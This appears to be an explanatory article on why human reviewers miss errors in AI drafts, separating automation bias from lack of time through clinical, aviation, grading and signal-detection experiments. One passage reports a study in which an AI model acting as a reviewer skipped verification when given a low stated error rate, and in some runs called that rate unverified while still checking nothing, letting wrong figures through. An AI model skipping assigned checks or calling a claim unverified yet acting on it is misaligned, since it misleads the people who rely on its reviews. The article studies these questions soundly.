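# Automation bias or lack of time: how experiments tell why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

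## Two explanations for an error that a reviewer lets through

Organisations that use AI to draft text or suggest decisions usually have a person review and correct the output before it takes effect. For example, a physician reads a drafted reply before it goes to the patient, and a pathologist looks at the slide before signing a suggested diagnosis. These reviewers miss many errors, and researchers offer two main explanations. One is automation bias, in which people rely on the machine instead of checking for themselves. The other is that people have too little time and attention to check. Both lead reviewers to approve drafts that contain errors, so observing them at their ordinary work does not show which explanation is right.

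### The patient-message simulation

A simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 fits both explanations. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, two of the researchers, describes the set-up. Twenty primary care physicians each read 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages and edited them as they saw fit. Four of the drafts contained an error: a typo in a medicine's name, outdated vaccination advice, a reply that understated the urgency of a possible blood clot, and a reply that overlooked a child's signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

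The physicians missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one physician caught all four. For each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to correct it, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35% to 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. At most nine physicians therefore sent a given faulty draft unedited, while at least 13 missed its error. This implies, though neither source states it, that at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in.

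A survey of the physicians after the experiment gives some support to both explanations. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate, which looks like misplaced trust. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and the researchers suggest that the run of sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. But 80% also said that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload. Primary care physicians get almost 50 electronic messages from patients a day and spend more than half the day on messaging and documentation. The researchers acknowledge that such physicians may be so overextended that they will adopt any technology that promises relief, whatever the risk. Biro and Ratwani also list automation bias as a possible cause,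 but they link it to overwork, so the two explanations overlap.

The study's design cannot separate the two explanations. All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, and accounts of the study mention no group with a deadline, no group with extra time and no group that answered the same messages unaided. Without these comparisons, nobody can tell how many of the misses a few more minutes would have prevented or how many the drafts caused. Even without a draft, a tired physician answering the parent of a vomiting child may also think of a stomach virus first, and a physician who is behind on the vaccination guidance would have written the same outdated advice.

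The sample was also small, with twenty physicians and four errors, but this is a smaller concern because the misses were so common. Improvements in AI models since the study matter little too. The researchers fixed the number of faulty drafts, so the result concerns how people review rather than how often a current model makes errors.

### Terms

Research on the question relies on a handful of terms, which the review of drafted replies can illustrate.

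| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Using a machine's output as a substitute for one's own checking, so that its errors get through | A physician approves a reply because it came from a system that is usually right |
| Commission error | Acting on wrong machine advice | The physician sends the outdated vaccination advice in the draft |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | The draft contains no warning about ketoacidosis, and the physician does not think of it |
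| Time pressure | A deadline or timer that leaves less time than the person would otherwise take | The physician has one minute for a reply that takes three to check |
| Workload | The total demand on a reviewer's attention, including other tasks and the number of items waiting | Forty more messages are waiting, and so is a patient in the next room |
| Verification | Consulting evidence independent of the AI's output before accepting it | The physician looks up the medicine in the patient's record |

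*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 paper on AI in clinical documentation, notes that AI output is fluent whether or not it is correct. A reviewer can therefore learn very little about a draft's accuracy from the quality of the prose, and reading it twice does not verify it. Omission and commission errors are also harder to separate in drafted text than in a cockpit, where a warning light is either on or off. The ketoacidosis draft left out a warning and offered generic advice about stomach viruses, so a physician who sent it made both kinds of error.

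Time pressure and workload usually occur together, but an experimenter can create time pressure alone by giving a physician thirty seconds for a single message, or a heavy workload alone by giving them a full inbox and no deadline. AI can add to the workload. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The system drafted a reply to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and the staff used only 19.4% of the drafts.

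### Where the term comes from

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research in the 1990s. Airlines and safety agencies had automated much of the cockpit to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka suspected that the automation would make new kinds of error possible. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, reviews four years of joint work on the idea. Mosier and colleagues formally defined automation bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental shortcut. Papers in quite different fields still quote this definition, including *Michael is better than Mehmet*, on automated advice in hiring, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017).

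One of Skitka's experiments compared people working with and without an automated aid, a comparison that the patient-message simulation lacked. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it on an average of 3.92 of them. Overall, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly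 to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for students without it.

Both groups had the same flying tasks at the same pace, so lack of time alone cannot explain the difference in missed events. The students with the aid did not clearly put their attention to better use elsewhere, since the two groups did not differ significantly at the joystick task. The experiment does not show how much the effect depended on being busy. Every student was steering the whole time, and one who only had to watch the gauges might have caught the events that the aid missed.

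Mosier's definition describes a behaviour without mentioning a motive. Read literally, it covers both a physician who skips a check because they lack time and one who sees no need for it. When researchers treat automation bias and lack of time as rival causes, they use "automation bias" more narrowly, to mean relying on the machine even when there is time to check.

### What might be going on in the reviewer's head

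If over-trust explains the error, the reviewer believes that the draft is better than it is, so checking seems pointless and extra time would go unused or go to something else. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of the drop reflects the help that a right suggestion gives, since the comparison is with right suggestions rather than with none, but the drop is still hard to explain unless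 the radiologists deferred a good deal to the suggestions. The review adds that confident, fluent text from a language model may strengthen automation bias, but it found no study that tested this directly.

People can over-trust a machine without overestimating its general reliability. Skitka's students thought that their aid caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they followed its bad advice. The students who made the most errors tended to agree that following the aid made them more accurate (the correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.59 for commission errors) and that it let them off-load responsibility (0.44 and 0.66). It is unclear whether students who rated the aid as more reliable made more or fewer errors, because the text of Skitka's report contradicts the signs in its table. These are correlations among 39 people, but they suggest that a reviewer can sincerely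 say that drafts are sometimes wrong and still let through errors in the one on the screen.

On the lack-of-time account, the reviewer knows that the draft may well be wrong but doesn't have enough time to check it. In a companion simulation that Biro and Ratwani describe, physicians took almost four and a half minutes to correct each AI-written note of a clinic visit. Messages are shorter, but checking almost 50 a day for even two minutes each would take more than an hour and a half. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) makes the related point that mistakes by a tool sold mainly on its speed can take up physicians' time. A reviewer with too little time may sensibly choose to check only some drafts, and some errors will get through as a result, even though the reviewer's beliefs about the drafts are accurate.

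Under both explanations, the reviewer did not check. Skitka tried to test this assumption with written scenarios about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. Participants read conflicting information from a computer and a set of gauges, along with how reliable each source was. If people discount other evidence once they have a computer's advice, they should have favoured the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choices were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people who follow bad advice in a simulator have mostly failed to look at the other evidence. But these were hypothetical choices on paper, and participants had already been shown the contrary evidence. The results are therefore little evidence of why a busy person fails to look, and over-trust and lack of time remain equally good explanations.

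A third possibility is that the reviewer looks at the evidence and still does not see the error. Lyell and colleagues point to studies in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had consulted all the information they needed to reject it, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing". They also say that the literature has not established which of the proposed causes of automation bias are genuine, or when they apply. This pattern may explain why the physicians who edited a faulty draft left the error in, though they may equally have improved the tone of the reply without opening the record.

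A reviewer can miss an error by not checking the draft or by checking it and not finding the error, and a miss rate alone doesn't distinguish the two. Let *v* be the chance that a reviewer compares a faulty draft with something independent of it, such as the patient's record, a reference work or the reviewer's own clinical knowledge. Let *d* be the chance that the comparison exposes the error. The reviewer then catches a share *v* × *d* of the errors. The physicians in the 2025 simulation caught about a third. They may have checked a third of the faulty drafts and found every error in those (*v* = 1/3, *d* = 1), checked all of them and found a third of the errors (*v* = 1, *d* = 1/3), or done something in between. Over-trust lowers *v*. Lack of time also lowers *v*, and probably *d*, because a hurried comparison is less thorough. In looking but not seeing, *d* is low even when the reviewer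 has enough time.

The two causes can also work together. A reviewer who lacks the time for every check has to decide which parts of the draft to trust, and will skip the checks that seem least likely to find an error. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the older experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that automation complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Recent work on AI drafts tends to name both causes without examining how they are related. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, a 2026 paper on AI-drafted letters to cancer patients, warns that reviewers over-trust AI output and, in the next sentence, that they perform worse under real workflow pressure.

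Where a hospital should spend money to reduce the errors that reach patients depends on which explanation applies. Extra time per message helps physicians who wanted to check the draft but couldn't, and does little for those who saw no reason to check. The reverse is true of a course on the failings of AI. Neither measure may do much for a physician who opens the record and still misses the error.

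## How an experiment separates trust from lack of time

### The reviewer's choice

A physician who approves a drafted reply without opening the patient's record has decided, perhaps without much thought, that a check isn't worth the time. Let *p* be the chance, as the physician sees it, that the draft contains an error. Let *q* be the chance that a check would find the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through and *c* the cost of the time spent checking. Checking pays when

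*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, derives this rule for referees and other busy readers of research papers. A reader who trusts a paper without checking it loses *L* if the paper is wrong, which has probability *p*. A reader who checks it gives up *c*, and still loses *L* if the paper is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability *p* × (1 − *q*). Checking therefore reduces the expected loss from errors by *p* × *q* × *L*. Kuhle treats *c* as the attention a check takes, multiplied by the value of a unit of attention. That value rises when more papers compete for the same readers, so *c* can rise even if the check takes just as long.

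Suppose that a check takes 3 minutes and finds 80% of errors, that an error missed now takes 60 minutes to repair later, and that 10% of drafts contain one. A physician who believes that only 2% of drafts contain an error expects a check to save 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, and skips it. A physician who knows the true figure expects to save 4.8 minutes, and checks. But when the queue of messages is long, a minute now may be worth two minutes later. The 3-minute check is then equivalent to 6 minutes of later work, so the well-informed physician skips it too. Checking is worthwhile if the physician believes that more than 6.25% of drafts contain an error on a quiet day, or more than 12.5% on a busy one. Both physicians can therefore approve the same faulty draft without checking it, one because of a false belief and the other because of the queue.

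A low *L*, which counts only the reviewer's own loss, has the same effect. If a colleague does half of the later repair work, the well-informed physician expects a check to save only 2.4 minutes, and skips it even on a quiet day. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that workers who weigh only what they themselves gain and lose can check less than their employer would like, even without any bias or mistaken belief. So if people have plenty of time and still don't check, that doesn't by itself show that they trust the machine too much.

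Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI got the right answer 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it were right 60% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) argues that over-trust would make people faster and more often wrong, but so would having accurate beliefs about the model and little to lose from a wrong answer. Lijo concludes that the published data cannot distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could distinguish them by varying the stakes or by telling participants how often the model is wrong on the task.

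Some evidence suggests that people do weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money, and also when the AI's explanation was easier to check. The researchers did not examine trust, so beliefs about the AI may also have mattered. The results do not imply that people check as often as they should, and researchers who work with flight and process-control simulators disagree about how often that is.

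### Comparing four groups

To separate the effect of the AI from the effect of lack of time, researchers need four groups: people with enough time and no AI, people with enough time and the AI, people with little time and no AI, and people with little time and the AI. The table gives invented figures for the share of errors each group might miss.

| | Ample time | Short time |
| --- | --- | --- |
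| No AI | 20% | 35% |
| AI | 30% | 60% |

The hurried group with AI misses 60% of errors, 40 percentage points more than the unhurried group without it. AI adds 10 points when time is ample, and lack of time adds 15 points without AI. If the two effects only added up, the hurried group with AI would miss 45%. The other 15 points are the interaction between AI and lack of time.

The interaction can't be attributed to either cause alone, because it appears only when both are present. Giving the hurried group with AI more time would cut its misses from 60% to 30%, a drop of 30 points. Taking away the AI instead would cut them to 35%, a drop of 25 points. The two drops add up to 55 points, more than the 40-point rise, because each includes the interaction. One researcher could therefore attribute 30 of the 40 points to lack of time, another could attribute 25 to the AI, and both would be describing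 the data correctly.

The interaction could come from automation bias that emerges under pressure, but the well-informed physician would produce one too. Ortega and Stocker (2016), in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, gave people puzzles with different time limits and found that they gradually fell back on learned patterns of choice as time got shorter. A reviewer with a habit of accepting drafts might likewise do so more often when hurried, with no change in how much they trust the AI. The well-informed physician checks drafts on quiet days and skips the check on busy ones, whereas a busy physician with no draft still has to work out a reply.

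The interaction can also be negative. In *Human and Machine*, Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) model a decision-maker with limited attention who receives input from a machine. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that the input can increase the person's mental effort, and that this happens when time pressure or multitasking constrains the person most. If that effort went into finding errors, a hurried group with AI could miss fewer errors than the 45% expected from simple addition.

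The comparison between the two groups with ample time gives the most direct evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense. In the invented data, these groups differ by 10 points, though some of that difference may come from people who had the time but little reason to use it.

The size of an interaction depends on whether the two effects are expected to add or multiply. In the table, the AI multiplies misses by 1.5 when time is ample, and short time multiplies them by 1.75 when there is no AI. If the effects multiplied instead of adding, the fourth group would miss 52.5%, leaving only 7.5 points unexplained. An interaction is also harder to measure precisely than a difference between two groups, because the estimate combines the random error of four. If the groups are equally large and equally variable, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. A small study that reports no significant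 interaction may therefore have had too few participants to detect one.

The groups without AI also help to measure reliance. The overreliance rate counts everyone who gives the AI's wrong answer, including people who would have made the same mistake on their own. If participants answer alone before seeing the advice, researchers can count how many change their minds. When the advice comes first and there is no earlier answer to compare, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance using the group without AI. It divides the shift towards the AI's answer by the share of that group whose answers differed from the AI's.

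Suppose everyone who goes wrong in the invented experiment gives the AI's wrong answer. With ample time, 80% of unaided people get the answer right, and the AI lowers that to 70%, so it has misled 12.5% of those who would otherwise have been right (10 ÷ 80). With short time, it lowers the share from 65% to 40%, so it has misled 38% (25 ÷ 65). Showing people the AI's answer only after they have given their own would make this estimate unnecessary, but it would also make everyone do the task themselves. The experimenter wants to know whether physicians skip that work when they can, as they can with a finished draft on the screen.

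### What participants believe about the aid

The AI has to be equally accurate in every condition. If it made more mistakes on the items that people reviewed in a hurry, the extra misses might be due to the AI rather than the hurry. Researchers therefore often prepare the AI's answers in advance and choose what share of them are wrong. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) set the average accuracy of a simulated AI at 70% for puzzles that people solved with or without a timer.

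Telling participants how accurate the AI is gives them all the same *p*, provided that they believe it. Otherwise they have to judge its accuracy from the answers they see, and the first few can matter a great deal. Swaroop and colleagues made the AI's first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that early mistakes can make people distrust an AI. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) include an early mistake in the registered plan for an object-counting experiment, in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*. One of the AI's first two recommendations is correct and the other is off by one, in random order, to test whether an early mistake affects what people do later.

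Lijo changed only the stated error rate, but used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the reviewer instead of people. The model checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. The model was told that looking up a figure would take 3 minutes and that an error that got through would take up 10 hours. When Lijo gave the true error rate, the model looked up figures in all 40 reviews and no error got through. When Lijo gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

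The checking inequality predicts this. Looking up all nine figures takes 27 minutes, while the expected loss from not checking is 180 minutes at an error rate of 30% and 18 minutes at 3%. In another 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the model called the rate unverified but checked nothing. One model's response to the times in its instructions is not evidence of how people behave, but the same design would work with people.

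Researchers who don't tell participants the AI's accuracy can ask them to estimate it, and can pay them in a way that rewards honest answers. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky plan to do this with a quadratic scoring rule in their experiment, which also varies the penalty for wrong answers. In the simplest version of the rule, a participant states the probability *r* that the AI's next answer is right. The payment is 1 − (1 − *r*)² if it is right and 1 − *r*² if it is wrong. A participant who believes the probability is 70% can expect 0.79 by saying so, but only 0.70 by claiming to be certain. Whatever the participant believes, the honest answer has the highest expected payment, though people who dislike risk may still move their answers towards 50%.

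After some experience with the AI, participants in the planned experiment will divide a set of tokens among ranges of its possible accuracy. This distinguishes a person who is confident that the AI is right about two-thirds of the time from one who has no idea and gives a similar average. Participants will do this only once, because asking more often, though it would track changes in belief, might also remind them that the AI makes mistakes and so alter their behaviour. The tokens measure belief about the AI's average accuracy, which, as Skitka's students showed, can differ from belief about the answer on the screen.

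Many studies use a trust questionnaire instead, which is simpler but predicts behaviour poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust in an AI were more likely to follow its advice, but the correlation was only 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. The correlation between trust and use of the underlying evidence was −0.29. People who say they trust an AI seem to check somewhat less, but a questionnaire could not reliably identify the people who don't check.

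An experiment should also be able to detect too little trust. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. If a study had included only wrong AI answers, the same radiologists' lack of trust would have looked like careful review.

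### Making time short

A hard deadline ends the task when the time is up. If a check takes three minutes and the deadline is thirty seconds, nobody can check, whatever they believe about the draft. The experiment then measures how well people do without checking, but not how many would have checked with enough time. Researchers must also decide how to score items that people did not finish, since counting them as misses makes time pressure look more harmful and leaving them out makes it look less harmful.

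When people can keep working after a visible timer runs out, they choose how long to spend. Swaroop and colleagues used a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, and then showed negative numbers while the participant could still answer. A person who stops checking when the numbers turn red has decided that finishing promptly matters more than checking further. Another person may ignore the timer and feel no pressure, so the experimenter has to record how long people actually took.

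With either method, the same limit can be tight for one group and generous for another. Sixty seconds may be too short to solve a puzzle alone but long enough to check a proposed solution. If both groups get sixty seconds, the group working alone is under more pressure, and part of any interaction may come from that difference. Experimenters can equalise the pressure by setting each group's limit as a fraction of the time it takes without a deadline, but the groups then get different amounts of time. The better choice depends on the question. A hospital that gives physicians three minutes per message, with or without AI, would want results from an experiment with equal time limits.

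Experimenters can test the same people with and without a deadline, or compare separate groups. Testing the same people cancels out the differences between fast and slow workers, so the experiment needs fewer participants, but people may carry habits from one condition into the next. Swaroop and colleagues saw participants keep working quickly after the timer was removed, and ran a second experiment with separate groups.

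### Recording checks and scoring decisions

A log of reviewers' checks helps show whether a reviewer who missed an error had looked for it. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky will record separately when participants reveal the AI's answer and when they press a button to adopt it. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer could see the source figures only by calling a lookup tool, which logged each call. In reviews of drafts with a true error rate of 30%, whenever the model looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure (20 out of 20 times). It missed 16 errors, all in briefs where it had looked up no such line. In the formula for the share of errors caught, *v* × *d*, this means that *d* was 1 and that every missed error came from a check the model didn't make.

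Logs of human reviewers are harder to interpret. A physician can open a record without reading it, or know the patient well enough to spot the error without opening the record. Putting the record behind a button also makes checking take slightly more effort, so people may check less than they would if it were already on the screen.

When there is no record of how reviewers checked a draft, researchers can still learn something from the pattern of right and wrong decisions. Signal detection theory lets them separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they choose one of them. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The method requires reviewers to see both sound and faulty drafts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example,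 gave participants AI drafts for five projects, three with errors and two without, and counted both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas for checking a text. Let *H* be the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *F* the share of true statements that they wrongly change. The function *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

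sensitivity (d′) = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A reviewer with higher sensitivity is better at telling errors from true statements. A reviewer with a higher criterion needs stronger evidence before changing anything, and so accepts more of the draft. The next table applies the formulas to four invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | True statements changed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
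| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Readier to accept | 45% | 3% | 1.76 | 1.00 |
| Worse at telling errors from truth | 45% | 25% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Careful, but skips half the drafts | 35% | 5% | 1.26 | 1.02 |

The middle two reviewers miss the same share of errors for different reasons. One can tell good from bad almost as well as the careful reviewer but rarely intervenes, as an over-trusting person might. The other intervenes often and in the wrong places, as someone with no time to look anything up might. But the last row shows why the two measures cannot identify the cause. A careful reviewer who skips half the drafts has a lower sensitivity and a higher criterion, and both values are the same whether the reviewer skipped those drafts out of trust or for lack of time.

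A high criterion isn't necessarily a bias either. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If both kinds are equally harmful and 10% of statements are wrong, a reviewer should change a statement only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely for a wrong statement as for a true one. If 2% are wrong, the evidence should be at least 49 times as likely. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) makes a similar point about people who work with an alarm or other detector. They should use two criteria, one for when the system signals a problem and a stricter one for when it doesn't. So a person who accepts a case more readily after the system passes it may be using the system correctly.

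A reviewer who catches all the errors or none has an infinite *z*, and this is more likely when there are few errors. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total. With four errors, as in the patient-message simulation, a physician who caught all four would score 4.5 ÷ 5 = 90%, and one who caught none would score 10%. The correction moves these scores by 10 percentage points, so an experimenter who wants to use these measures needs many more than four errors.

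In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection to study AI advice. They asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time, and some could explore evidence from the AI without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the conditions, so a comparison of accuracy alone would have shown no effect of the advice. But the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower for people who received recommendations than for people without AI, depending on what came with the recommendations.

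The criterion in this experiment measures how readily people said that a theme was present, not how readily they agreed with the AI. A lower criterion meant more false alarms and fewer missed themes. People who received only a recommendation were the fastest, at 28.9 seconds per decision, compared with 48.5 seconds for those who explored evidence without a recommendation. Benk and Miller did not vary the time available, so the results don't show whether a deadline would have changed the criterion, the sensitivity or both.

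### The same text under two labels

When an experiment compares people with and without AI, the groups differ in more than trust, because those with AI also have a finished answer in front of them. A label swap removes that difference. Everyone reviews the same text, errors included, but the researcher tells some of them that an AI wrote it and others that a person did. If the first group misses more errors, the cause must be what people think about AI, because only the label differs.

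Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI grader. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. The mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

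With the harsh mark, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.38 points when the label named a colleague and 1.58 points when it named an AI. That difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the gap under the human label, and it rises to 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics. With the lenient mark, the average gap was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, which is not a significant difference. The estimate for the lenient mark is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41), but the researchers also report that the label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions.

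Lack of time is an unlikely explanation for the effect, because teachers in both groups had the same exercise and the same list, and could work out the fair mark by counting correct answers. But the effect is small compared with the error that remained when teachers thought the harsh mark of 5 came from a colleague. Those teachers were still 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, and keeping the 5 would have put them 3 points from it. People also defer to colleagues or don't bother to count. Swapping the label cancels out whatever the two groups have in common, so it measures only the extra deference to AI, which can be zero even when reviewers rely on the AI far too much.

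The reasons for the extra deference are less clear. After giving their mark, the teachers rated the grader's ability, sense of responsibility and other qualities. The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect of the label on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for 47%. They calculated these shares separately, so the two overlap and cannot be added. They call the analysis suggestive because they collected the ratings after the teachers had seen who supplied the mark. Something they did not measure may also have influenced both the ratings and the teachers' own marks. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more able.

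The result of a label swap also depends on what AI is compared with. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, presented 372 Danish primary care physicians with written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The physicians decided on a diagnosis and treatment, received further evidence and decided again. Some received an AI prediction, and others received the result of an equally accurate dipstick, a routine urine test. This compares trust in AI with trust in a familiar instrument, whereas the Greek experiment compared it with trust in a colleague. Because the physicians decided twice, the researchers could see how much each one's decisions changed in response to the evidence.

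Goulas and colleagues did not vary how much time teachers had, and they note that time pressure and fatigue in real grading might make teachers rely more on the AI or more on their own judgement. Repeating the swap with a short and a long deadline would show whether hurried teachers defer to AI in particular or to whoever supplied the mark.

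## Flight and process-control simulators: adding tasks

Psychologists studied how busy people supervise machines decades before AI drafts existed. In a flight simulator, an experimenter can add or remove a task without changing the automation's accuracy. Much of this work concerns complacency, or poor monitoring of the automation. NASA's coding manual for incident reports traced complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", so the word already implied misplaced trust.

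### Watching the gauges while flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. In one, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored a set of gauges for them. In the other, monitoring was their only task.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in detail an experiment with 24 adults that appears to be the first of the two. Participants used a joystick to keep a target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Four gauges beside these tasks showed temperature and pressure. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. If the automation detected the fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it in four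 seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

The researchers varied how many faults the automation missed, and whether that number stayed the same.

| Automation | Share of faults it detected | Faults left to the participant per ten minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant, high reliability | 87.5% | 2 of 16 |
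| Constant, low reliability | 56.25% | 7 of 16 |
| Variable reliability | 87.5% and 56.25% in turn | 2 and 7 in turn |

Half of the people with constant automation had the high level and half had the low, so on average they had 4.5 faults to find every ten minutes, the same as people with variable automation. Everyone worked for two hours, in four sessions, and the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes.

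In the first ten minutes, people with constant and variable automation did not differ significantly. In all 11 later ten-minute blocks, those with variable automation found significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. After the fourth block they were finding over 80%, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The constant-automation group improved once the automation stopped working altogether, but never caught up with the other group.

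Workload cannot explain this gap, because both groups had the same tasks. Steering and fuel management did not differ significantly between the groups, so the people who monitored well did not neglect their flying. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the result from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it and that repetition strengthens it. On this view, automation that always performs equally well would settle people's opinion of it too early.

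Over-trust is a plausible explanation for that result, but it doesn't easily explain why people whose automation missed seven of 16 faults monitored it no better than people whose automation missed two. If they had judged the automation by its record, they should have trusted the worse version less. Consistency may therefore have affected people's checking habits more than their beliefs about accuracy. Parasuraman and colleagues found the lack of a difference somewhat surprising. But if the groups were equal in size, only six people had each constant level of reliability, too few to reveal a moderate difference.

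Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected the automation's failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Many researchers concluded that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks, a view that experiments on electronic prescribing later tested. If 24 of the 40 participants were in the first experiment, the single-task result comes from the other 16.

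Some of the misses in the busy condition probably had little to do with the automated monitor, because having more to do also made people worse at monitoring without one, at least at first. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people watched the gauges without any help. They responded faster when the researchers automated either the steering or the fuel management. They were also somewhat more accurate, though the gain in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance and faded with practice.

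The instructions also changed between practice and the main phase. During practice, the researchers asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention, and both groups detected most faults by hand. Before the main phase, they told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were now automated, but to keep watching for faults that the automation missed. Any drop in detection from the practice level therefore combines the effect of the automation with the effect of the new instructions.

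Monitoring can get worse over time even when people have little else to do. In a 1996 experiment with a similar flight simulation, the automation failed only once in half an hour. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, and the same decline appeared in a simpler task.

### How often a busy person should look

Around 2000, the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks should only rarely check a system that rarely fails, and will miss some failures even if they do this correctly. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

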